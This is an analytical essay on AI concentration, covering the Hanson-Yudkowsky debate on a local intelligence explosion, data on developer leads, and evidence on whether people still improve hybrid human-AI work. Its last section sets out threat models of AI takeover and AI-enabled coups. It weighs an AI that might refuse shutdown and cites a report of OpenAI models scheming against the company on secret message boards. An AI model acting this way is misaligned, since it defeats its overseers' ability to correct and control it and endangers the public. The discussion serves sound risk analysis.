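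If the AI-only version did at least as well, that would count against the hybrid view in that agency. It would be strong evidence against the view in general if the same thing happened in medicine, scientific research and management, and continued when circumstances changed, for example after a new law or during an epidemic. If the AI-only agency did worse only because claimants refused to talk to it or the law required a human signature, a weaker version of the view would still hold, in which people are needed for trust and permission but not for thinking.

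Heylighen's argument would fail if a laboratory's AI kept making major discoveries for years while almost cut off from the outside world. The claim that intelligence is always social would be weaker if one system regularly outperformed groups with the same resources. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Yang and Shi are only weak evidence that single systems do this, because their teams contained no people and lacked the differences in knowledge and experience that Evans and colleagues expect a society of people and AI to use.

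## Whether one developer can pull away from the rest

All four positions depend on whether an improvement in AI stays inside the project that makes it. If it does, one developer can pull away, and everyone else's plans for personal agents, markets of agents or mixed institutions will need that developer's consent. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in blog posts in late 2008.

### Local or shared improvement

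*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability", and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours. Hanson also expected fast growth, and guessed that an economy of machine minds might double in size every week to every month. They disagreed more deeply about whether the increase would be local.

Yudkowsky, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, based his case on how hard it is to move knowledge between artificial minds. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts end up in different languages, even if both run the same code. Different designs make translation harder still. Programmers in 2008 did not buy learned knowledge to plug into a new AI, because it was easier to repeat the learning from raw data. He thought improvements to an AI's own code would be just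 as hard to trade. A few general insights might be worth selling, but only an AI that understood AI theory could use them, and such an AI would already be close to improving itself.

He also doubted that specialised AIs could get far by trading with each other. Human skill at biology research draws on many parts of the mind, so he compared an AI that could do only biology research to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

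Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in a great variety of styles and then converge. He cited designs that lost out, such as steam-powered cars and Engelbart's computer tools. Once a standard settles, he argued, groups that share improvements overtake loners who start from scratch. He thought the incompatible designs that Yudkowsky saw at AI conferences were typical of visionaries, and that commercial software firms try much harder to be compatible. He also argued that a mind, like a cell or an economy, needs a great deal of accumulated content as well as a good design. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes intelligence as a collection of many tools, none of them fully general, which would mean there is no single trick for one project to find and keep.

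Hanson thought the growth in Yudkowsky's story was implausible too. An AI would have to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude, or about 60 doublings, in roughly a week to go from insignificance to ruling the world. Yudkowsky said he was not claiming this. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more after that.

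Events since then have partly supported both of them. Designs converged, as Hanson expected. Nearly all leading language models are versions of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017, so a technique that improves one often improves the others. The apple problem also turned out to be smaller than it looked, because language models can learn from each other's text. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and so cheaply acquires some of its abilities. But each laboratory still does most of its models' training itself, from raw data, as Yudkowsky expected. Distillation also doesn't transfer the know-how for making the next model, so a developer that relies on it will probably stay behind.

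### The arithmetic of a lead

If capability doubles every *d* months, a developer that is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its follower.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month | Every half-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 128 times | 16,384 times |

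A three-month lead is a minor advantage if capability doubles every four months, because the leader is less than one doubling ahead. If capability doubles every half-month, the same lead is six doublings. Hanson's guess for the doubling time, a week to a month, is short enough for small delays to produce large gaps.

The formula assumes that the follower travels the same path as the leader, just later. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it does. Suppose one developer is three months ahead while capability doubles every four months, and an AI research tool then cuts the doubling time to half a month. If both developers get the tool on the same day, the leader remains 1.7 times as capable, but the follower needs only about 11 days, rather than three months, to reach the leader's present level. If the follower has to invent the tool itself and does so three months later, it is still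 three months behind, but the leader is by then 64 times as capable.

A developer can have a large lead on some measure without having a proportionate lead in power. A model that can finish tasks twice as long does not give its owner twice as much money or twice as many soldiers. If effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, a developer with a three-month lead has about 1.8 times as much of it as its rival. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether new abilities arrive in proportion to effective computing power or whether each equal step in ability requires multiplying it again. In the second case, a 1.8-fold advantage could be barely noticeable.

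How much a better model helps a developer pull ahead also depends on the kind of contest. If two models are searching the same browser for security flaws, the slightly better one may find the important flaw first and win everything. But a drug company whose model is 64 times as good as its rival's still has to wait for the patients in its trial to recover.

### How long leads have lasted

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted about three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted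 about seven weeks.

These figures are for individual models, apparently including those replaced by the same developer's next model, so a company's lead could last longer than seven weeks. They are still evidence against the idea that whoever gets ahead stays ahead, as is the fact that GPT-4's developer lost a one-year lead.

The top-ranked developer has kept changing since September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a different index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, thezvi calls it the latest frontier model, but he found it less useful than its predecessor in many ways and kept using mainly Claude Opus 5.5. When the leaders are this close, their order depends partly on the task.

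The gap between countries has been more stable. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, so the gap is also a rough guide to how far open models lag. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at a year or less for models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card. But developers can tune a model towards well-known tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

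A developer can trail the leader by less time than before and still be just as far behind in capability, because the best models now improve faster. Epoch AI calculates that they gained about eight index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. At the later rate, a seven-month delay amounts to about nine points, so a Chinese developer seven months behind today may be as far behind on the index as a developer a year behind was in the GPT-4 era.

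A bigger weakness of all these rankings is that they include only models that outsiders can test. A laboratory that kept its best model to itself would drop out of the rankings just when its lead began to matter. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI already offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, only to security customers it has approved. In 2008, Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and others noticed the AI after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of.

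Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers what laboratories would do with a model that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected laboratories to keep it for internal use and a fifth expected them to release it publicly. On a broader question, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

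Those who expected secrecy mostly argued that a release would help competitors, or that computing power would earn more in research than in serving customers. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do the work of researchers who cost $1 million. The main argument for expecting a release was financial. A startup founder pointed out that laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue, which is difficult with a product nobody can buy. This argument is strong while laboratories depend on outside capital, but it would weaken if one of them could earn enough from a few private uses of its model, such as trading or drug discovery.

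### Whether AI research has begun to feed itself

A developer can pull away through self-improvement only if its AI makes its own research much faster than its rivals'. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models to rate how much Claude was leading.

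AI's share of the work is also different from the gain in speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. This may help explain why Anthropic's measurements have not found a sustained doubling in pace, despite the steep rise in Claude's share. The calculation leaves out experiments that nobody would have run without AI, so the true gain could be larger.

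Some evidence from outside the laboratories comes from Epoch AI, which examined contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, the share of working days on which contributors merged code requiring very high effort rose from about 2 to about 8 per cent. These programmers have become more productive, and AI is the obvious candidate to explain why. But this is one product, and writing more demanding code is only part of discovering how to build a better model.

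The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mostly expected progress in three stages. AI would first speed up researchers, then do parts of a project under their direction, and finally run whole research cycles by itself. Staff at the leading companies tended to see a clear path through all three stages, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, which they often expected to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the problem was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a machine can easily generate thousands of both.

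Staff at the companies see systems that academics do not, which is a reason to give their view more weight. But they also chose to work there, often because they already believed in rapid progress, and their employers benefit when investors believe in it too. The sample is not enough to determine who is right, since only 25 of the 182 researchers whom Field and colleagues invited took part, and the team found some of them by searching for work on this subject. Claude sorted the participants' positions into categories.

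The interviews took place in August and September 2025, when participants said AI systems could handle software tasks of one to two hours. One participant guessed that 40-hour tasks, one of the proposed milestones, were about five doublings away. By May 2026, METR estimated that the best model it had measured could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, an increase of three or four doublings. This is fast progress at carrying out work, but the measure does not test whether a model can choose a worthwhile experiment.

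Participants in 11 interviews named computing power as a possible limit on the loop. If it is, a laboratory with a million automated researchers may not have enough chips to run all their experiments. More ideas would then help less, and the advantage would go to whoever could run the most experiments. There could still be a single winner, but it would probably be the developer that already had the most hardware.

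### What money and chips do without a loop

The cost of building a leading model can concentrate AI development even if AI never improves itself. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown only about 1.5-fold. The cost of the largest runs therefore rises about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on a training run would have to spend about $13 billion five years later to keep up. Data centres on this scale can need a gigawatt of electricity, so a company has to secure power as well as chips.

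Very few organisations can pay such bills, but more than one can. Meta's budget of roughly $145 billion for 2026 has not made it the clear leader. High costs alone make a small group of powerful developers more likely than a single dominant one.

Chips are a tighter constraint, because money cannot always buy them. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* attributes a roughly tenfold American lead over China in computing power to Nvidia's chips and the export controls that keep the best ones from Chinese buyers. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that chip bans were his company's problem and that money never had been.

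The tenfold advantage in chips has produced a surprisingly small lead. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the chips and equally good algorithms should be about 12 months behind. Chinese developers are seven months behind on average. They may be using their chips more efficiently, or learning a good deal from the leaders. The comparison is rough, because a country's total is a poor guide to how many chips one company can use for one model. But it fits Hanson's picture of a field in which knowledge spreads between developers faster than hardware does.

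Big data centres are hard to avoid because the chips training a model have to keep exchanging results, and ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Researchers have found ways to let each group of machines work alone for many steps before sharing an update. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1 on machines across three continents, though at 10 billion parameters it was far smaller than the leading models of the time. Scattered training removes the need for one enormous site and lets many owners pool their chips. It does not narrow the tenfold gap, because the owners still need about as many chips in total and a single company can use the same technique to join up its own data centres.

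Falling prices do more to spread ability, though with a delay. Genewein and colleagues give what they call a conservative estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect most of what AI can do now to become a commodity sold by many interchangeable suppliers. They make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where last year's model may be useless against an opponent with this year's. A leader's newest abilities may therefore still give it power over its enemies, even though its customers soon stop depending on it for older ones.

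Leading developers also lose their secrets. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that any laboratory could keep its advantage, because staff change jobs, spies steal plans and other people make the same discovery. Hanson expected developers who feared being left behind to make a lead harder to keep by sharing some information or exchanging shares in each other's projects.

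Automated research could close the most ordinary of these leaks, in which an engineer who knows how a model works accepts a better offer from a rival. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people may understand the newest methods well enough to take them elsewhere. However, a thief who copied the weights of the AI doing the research would gain the equivalent of the whole research department at once.

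### Observations that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be how the lead between laboratories' best internal models, measured in months, changes as progress speeds up. If improvements spread, leads should shrink roughly in proportion to the time capability takes to double. If a laboratory kept a three-month lead while its doubling time fell from four months to one, its capability would rise from 1.7 times its rival's to eight times, and Yudkowsky's account would look right.

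OpenAI has taken a step towards such a comparison. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it published the perplexity of its base models over time and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower figure is better. If several laboratories tested their unreleased models on the same private texts, outsiders could estimate the pace of progress and the gaps between laboratories. The laboratories would be reporting their own results, but evaluators working inside them could check the figures. OpenAI has agreed to admit some evaluators, thezvi reports. Perplexity would still not reflect gains from later training, which teaches a model to reason or use tools.

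It would also help to know how long developers can keep their discoveries secret. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train equally good models with a tenth of the computing power. If rivals match it within a few months, the gain has spread. If they still need the original amount of computing power two years later, the laboratory has kept its advantage. Researchers could also compare the share of research that AI leads with the pace of progress. If Claude came to lead 80 per cent of Anthropic's research and the company still progressed no faster than its competitors, either the feedback loop from AI to AI research would be weak or competitors would have it too.

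The gap between developers with many chips and those with few offers a further test, because it should widen if the loop produces ideas faster than hardware can try them. The seven-month Chinese lag would grow to years if the tenfold difference in computing power began to compound. If a laboratory turned away paying customers to free chips for automated researchers, that would show it expected more from the loop than from sales. It would be harder to interpret a laboratory that kept buying chips but stopped releasing models, since it might be far ahead or might have built something it considered unsafe to sell.

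## Whether people remain a working part of hybrid systems

The benefits agency would still look like a hybrid if its caseworkers only signed off on decisions. People can stay in such a system because they improve its work enough to justify the time they take and the mistakes they add. They can also stay because a law, an owner or the public insists on having a person involved, whether or not the work improves.

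As AI improves, it gets harder for people to keep their place in a hybrid system on merit. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in one decision out of 100, each error costs $50,000, and a reviewer who catches half of them costs $100 per decision. Her review is worth paying for because it saves $250 per decision on average. If a better AI makes the error once in 1,000 decisions, the same review saves only $25. The reviewer still catches half of the errors, but her employer now loses $75 per decision, and more if she also overrules some correct decisions.

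### From chess teams to experiments

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working as partners. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a year later he played a match in which both sides could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with machines of their own. Kasparov attributed their win to their method of working with the programs. The best programs now play so well that a human partner has very little left to correct. Professional chess between people continues because audiences want to watch people play, even though computers play better.

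For other kinds of work, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Measured in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone.

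Combinations did worst on decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, scoring 0.27 below the better partner. On creative tasks, such as writing text or making an image, they scored 0.19 above the better partner. That gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that creative work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, which lets each partner contribute.

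Which partner was better alone mattered even more. One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People usually made the final decision, and probably those who knew birds could tell when to trust the AI, while those who were bad at spotting fake reviews could not. Across all the experiments, the combination did better than the person alone by 0.46 when the person was the better partner, and worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

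If this pattern holds, many of the gains from combining people with AI will become losses as AI improves. However, the analysis left out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, where a hybrid should have its greatest advantage.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. By 26 October 2026, they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI by itself, and in those the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the two working alone. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation. Only three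 of the earlier experiments had planned such a division in advance.

### Doctors and forecasters

Doctors' results have improved as researchers have found better ways to combine them with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnoses. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which the doctor and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when the doctor did, against 75 per cent with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from either combined score. The second trial's method brought doctors close to the AI's accuracy,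 but neither trial showed that doctors improved on the AI.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to think that people could remain a working part of hybrid systems. In the study, 101 American doctors each handled six cases based on real questions from general physicians to specialists: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI improved the doctors' plans, but leading models working alone still scored higher. The doctors exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the AI and often left out good advice it had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' actual plans or the AI's, because the doctors knew things the AI had missed.

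However, a second AI might supply the same corrections. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work. They did not test whether a model does better when paired with a doctor or with another model.

AI help can take doctors extra time even when it improves their work. In a different trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 raised 92 doctors' scores on managing patients by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Breast cancer screening in Sweden avoided this delay by dividing the work differently. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report a trial with 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists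 should read each scan and helped them detect cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and was no more likely to raise a false alarm. An earlier analysis found that it also cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The trial is good evidence that the hybrid works better than the old system, but it doesn't show whether the remaining readings by radiologists improved the result, because no group was screened by AI alone.

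In forecasting, a person can help without being as good as the AI. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster who makes different errors can add more than a stronger one who makes the same errors as the rest of the group. For example, an AI's forecasts might typically miss by 10 points and a person's by 15, with unrelated errors. The best weighted average gives the person 31 per cent of the weight and typically misses by 8.3 points. If the AI improves until it typically misses by only 5 points, the person's share of the weight falls to 10 per cent and the average misses by 4.7, a gain so small that it might not be worth the person's time. If the two tend to make the same errors, as they may when the person has read the AI's forecast first, the person could add nothing.

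In forecasting, it is unclear whether people or AI models are now the weaker partner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records, and ForecastBench is the institute's own test. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws on tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that the team of professional forecasters had beaten the team of bots in every comparison to date.

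Accuracy is also not always what the user wants. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery where AI improved the sales forecasts and reduced waste, yet sales fell. Somebody had to notice that the more accurate forecasts had not improved the business.

### What agents still need people for

The leading laboratories have strong reasons to automate their own research, so they are a good test of where people are hard to replace. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by August AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human work. Some human help has already become unnecessary. Teams that used to hold sessions to help colleagues with faulty experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

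In just over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. The figure covers about six months up to July, comes from an AI classifier, and leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It is a poor guide to how much human work these tasks needed, because it counts a brief correction the same as a rescue.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when nobody intervenes in an AI agent's research. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work.

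The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored their two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviews raised many of the faults that the authors later found and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So the agents had trouble both spotting faults and recognising when they called for a fresh start.

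Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and had their own answers to the same questions. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. At least with these models, a person who chose the direction and knew when to abandon it would have earned their place by improving the work.

### The review bottleneck

People can improve the work and still come under pressure to leave because they slow it down. Suppose a ten-hour job includes two hours of checking by a person, and AI can take over the other eight. If the AI does its part ten times as fast, the job takes 0.8 hours of AI work and two hours of checking, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even with an infinitely fast AI, the two hours of checking would remain, so the job can never become more than five times as fast.

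If people do a share *h* of the original work and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). The last column below assumes that AI could do the checking at the same speed as everything else.

| Speed of the AI's part | Speed of the whole job | Checking as a share of the time | Further speed-up from dropping the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 33 per cent | 1.2 times |
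| 10 times | 3.6 times | 71 per cent | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 96 per cent | 21 times |

A company gains little by dropping the human checker when its AI is slow, but when the AI is fast, the checker accounts for nearly all the delay, even though she works no slower than before. The company could keep her and ask her to work faster, but to make the whole job ten times as fast, she would have to finish two hours of work in 12 minutes. It could also hire more checkers to work on different jobs at once. This would raise total output, but each job would take as long as before and the wage bill would grow with output.

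*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through this problem. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally check before it goes in. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI, though developers chose when and how much to use it.

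The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that people commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

The reviewers were more diligent than these percentages suggest. The total number of changes had tripled, so people were commenting on roughly 1.7 times as many as before. But about nine times as many changes had no human reviewer.

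The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Perhaps human review had been catching few serious faults, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. It is also possible that the faults had yet to appear, since the researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the new code would be to maintain. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, and a count of undone changes would not show whether they were learning less.

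Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents don't account for the whole gap. AI-written code can also take more checking. One analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

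### Whether leaders will hand over strategy

The bottleneck argument applies most clearly to routine work, which an organisation does thousands of times. Drexler thought it much weaker for strategy, where leaders have time to judge the AI's advice. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a leader can quickly choose one. Leaders can also approve plans in advance that let machines respond quickly. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades of deliberation but allows for immediate retaliation. A leader who gave up the final choice would therefore gain little. Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removed them.

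Gwern's argument that competition turns tools into agents applies to leaders too, because rivals who delegate more may win. Two companies might use the same AI in different ways. One chief executive picks from its list of options, while the other always follows its first recommendation. If the first executive picks worse than the AI on average, her company falls behind. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, choosing from a list was the kind of task on which people most often worsened the results of a better AI. Her shareholders may then tell her to follow the first recommendation too. Drexler's exception would have become the usual way leaders lose control, although the shareholders who took it from her would also be people.

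Strategic planning may also have to speed up. If AI made an industry change ten times as fast, a plan that once lasted a year would last about five weeks. Leaders who still took months to deliberate would always be working from an outdated plan.

Competition probably pushes leaders to delegate more to AI when results come in quickly and clearly. A trading fund learns within days whether its managers' interventions lose money, and investors can leave. Governments face decisions about going to war only rarely, and the results take years to emerge and depend heavily on luck, so rivals would struggle to tell whether delegation had helped. Some strategic choices are also about aims. If the owners of a family firm prefer to keep it small, that is not an error a better AI would correct, although a larger competitor may still put them out of business.

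OpenAI's practice so far fits Drexler's view. In September 2026, it reported that people still set its research priorities and decided whether to release systems, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote. But this division of work may only reflect the agents' poor judgement, which Kirgis and colleagues also observed. The dispute will matter more if AI becomes clearly better at planning research than the people in charge.

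### Law, liability and trust

Rules can keep people in a system after they have stopped improving its performance. Drexler points out that in biomedical research, laws, regulations and institutional rules typically require human oversight of experiments on living subjects and of treatment, so oversight is part of the task. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Such rules apply however good the AI becomes, but human review makes a service slower and more expensive, so the pressure to relax them grows as AI improves.

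Liability raises what an error costs the company. In the example of the reviewer who saved $25 and cost $100, the company counted only its own loss of $50,000 per error. If each error does $500,000 of damage in total and a court makes the company pay for all of it, her review saves the company $250 and she keeps her job. But liability protects her only while she reduces the damage. If she overturned more good decisions than bad ones, it would give the company a reason to remove her.

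Trust depends on what customers and citizens will accept. A patient may want to hear a diagnosis from a doctor even if an AI made it, and may be willing to pay more or wait longer. This could preserve a good deal of human work, but much of it would be explaining and comforting. The doctor could keep that role without influencing the diagnosis.

### Deciding and only signing

Companies may also want a person in the system to take the blame. Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect doctors to review and take responsibility for every AI output, despite doctors' heavy workloads. Wu and colleagues think doctors cannot keep checking every case as AI produces more recommendations. A doctor in that position can be legally responsible for a decision she had no realistic chance to change.

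A person who decides can disagree with the AI and overrule it. That takes access to the evidence, enough time and skill to judge it, and the freedom to refuse without being punished for slowing things down. A person who only signs off has the formal power to refuse but lacks one or more of these.

It is hard to tell from how often people disagree with an AI whether they have good reason to trust it or have stopped checking it carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12 per cent. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped looking as carefully. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which makes the second explanation plausible, but patients'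 mortality did not change. Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half of the flagged clots to accepting nearly all of them.

Planting errors would be a better test of whether reviewers still make the decisions than measuring how often they agree with the AI. An agency could slip a few wrong recommendations into each reviewer's queue, count how many the reviewer caught, and stop the rest before they did harm. Airports similarly insert false images of weapons into baggage scans. A reviewer who agreed with the AI 99 per cent of the time but caught most of the planted errors would still be making the decisions.

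Courts can also treat a decision as automated when a person signs off on it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated people's scores automatically and passed them to lenders. The agency argued that its score was only preparation, because the lender made the final decision on each loan. The court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

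## Risks when capability or control is concentrated

One of the three dangers of concentration is that a single project or small group holding most advanced AI could do without people who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers, tax inspectors, engineers and caseworkers limit what their superiors can do because they can refuse, for example by not signing a document.

In a takeover, an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended, and nothing else is capable enough to stop it. In a seizure of power, the AI obeys its operators, who use it to rule everyone else. A single point of failure exists when so many people depend on one model that a fault affects them all at once, or when so much capability sits in one set of weights that a single theft captures all of it. This can cause harm even if neither the AI nor its operators intend any.

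Concentrating AI supply makes faults more damaging but gives thieves fewer targets. Suppose each supplier has a 1 per cent chance per year of a fault that disables its model. If ten suppliers each serve a tenth of a country's hospitals and their faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one supplier fails is nearly 10 per cent, but the affected hospitals can send their patients elsewhere. With a single supplier, the chance of a failure is only 1 per cent, but it would affect every hospital. The average number of hospitals affected is the same in both cases, but with a single supplier, patients would have nowhere else to go. A thief needs to steal only one model, and ten suppliers give him ten targets instead of one.

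### What better alignment changes

Alignment research can make an AI takeover less likely by making AI do what its operators want. But this also gives the operators a more reliable way to seize power.

Suppose a dominant system has a 10 per cent chance of taking over and, if it stays obedient, its operators have a 5 per cent chance of using it to seize power. The total risk is 14.5 per cent. If better alignment cuts the system's chance of taking over to 1 per cent, the total falls to about 6 per cent. But operators who trust their system may be more tempted to use it. If their chance of seizing power rises to 15 per cent, the total is nearly 16 per cent, higher than it was before alignment improved. The two dangers can also combine, because a group that replaces an army with AI has removed the soldiers who might have resisted a misaligned system.

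An AI that put the law ahead of its owner would refuse to help with a coup, but it might also refuse to be shut down. Developers could build one that refuses to take part in crimes but always accepts retraining. Its owner could then retrain it to stop refusing. Alignment alone therefore cannot prevent a seizure of power, and somebody other than the owner also needs a say in how the AI is trained.

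Zuckerberg's August essay is mostly about the danger that somebody will monopolise AI. Platformer objects that he treats safety as a question of who has power and neglects whether anyone can control the systems. It cites OpenAI models that schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. Zuckerberg does discuss losing control, but he relies on rival systems to prevent it. A rival can stop a misaligned system only if it is about as capable and doesn't have the same flaw.

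### Seizing power without followers

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Commanders of elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power without the help of people like these commanders, even in an established democracy.

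Military and government leaders could seize power most directly by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Nobody would have to plan a coup at the start, because each replacement might save money or make the army more effective. The danger would become obvious only when a leader gave an illegal order and nobody was left to refuse it.

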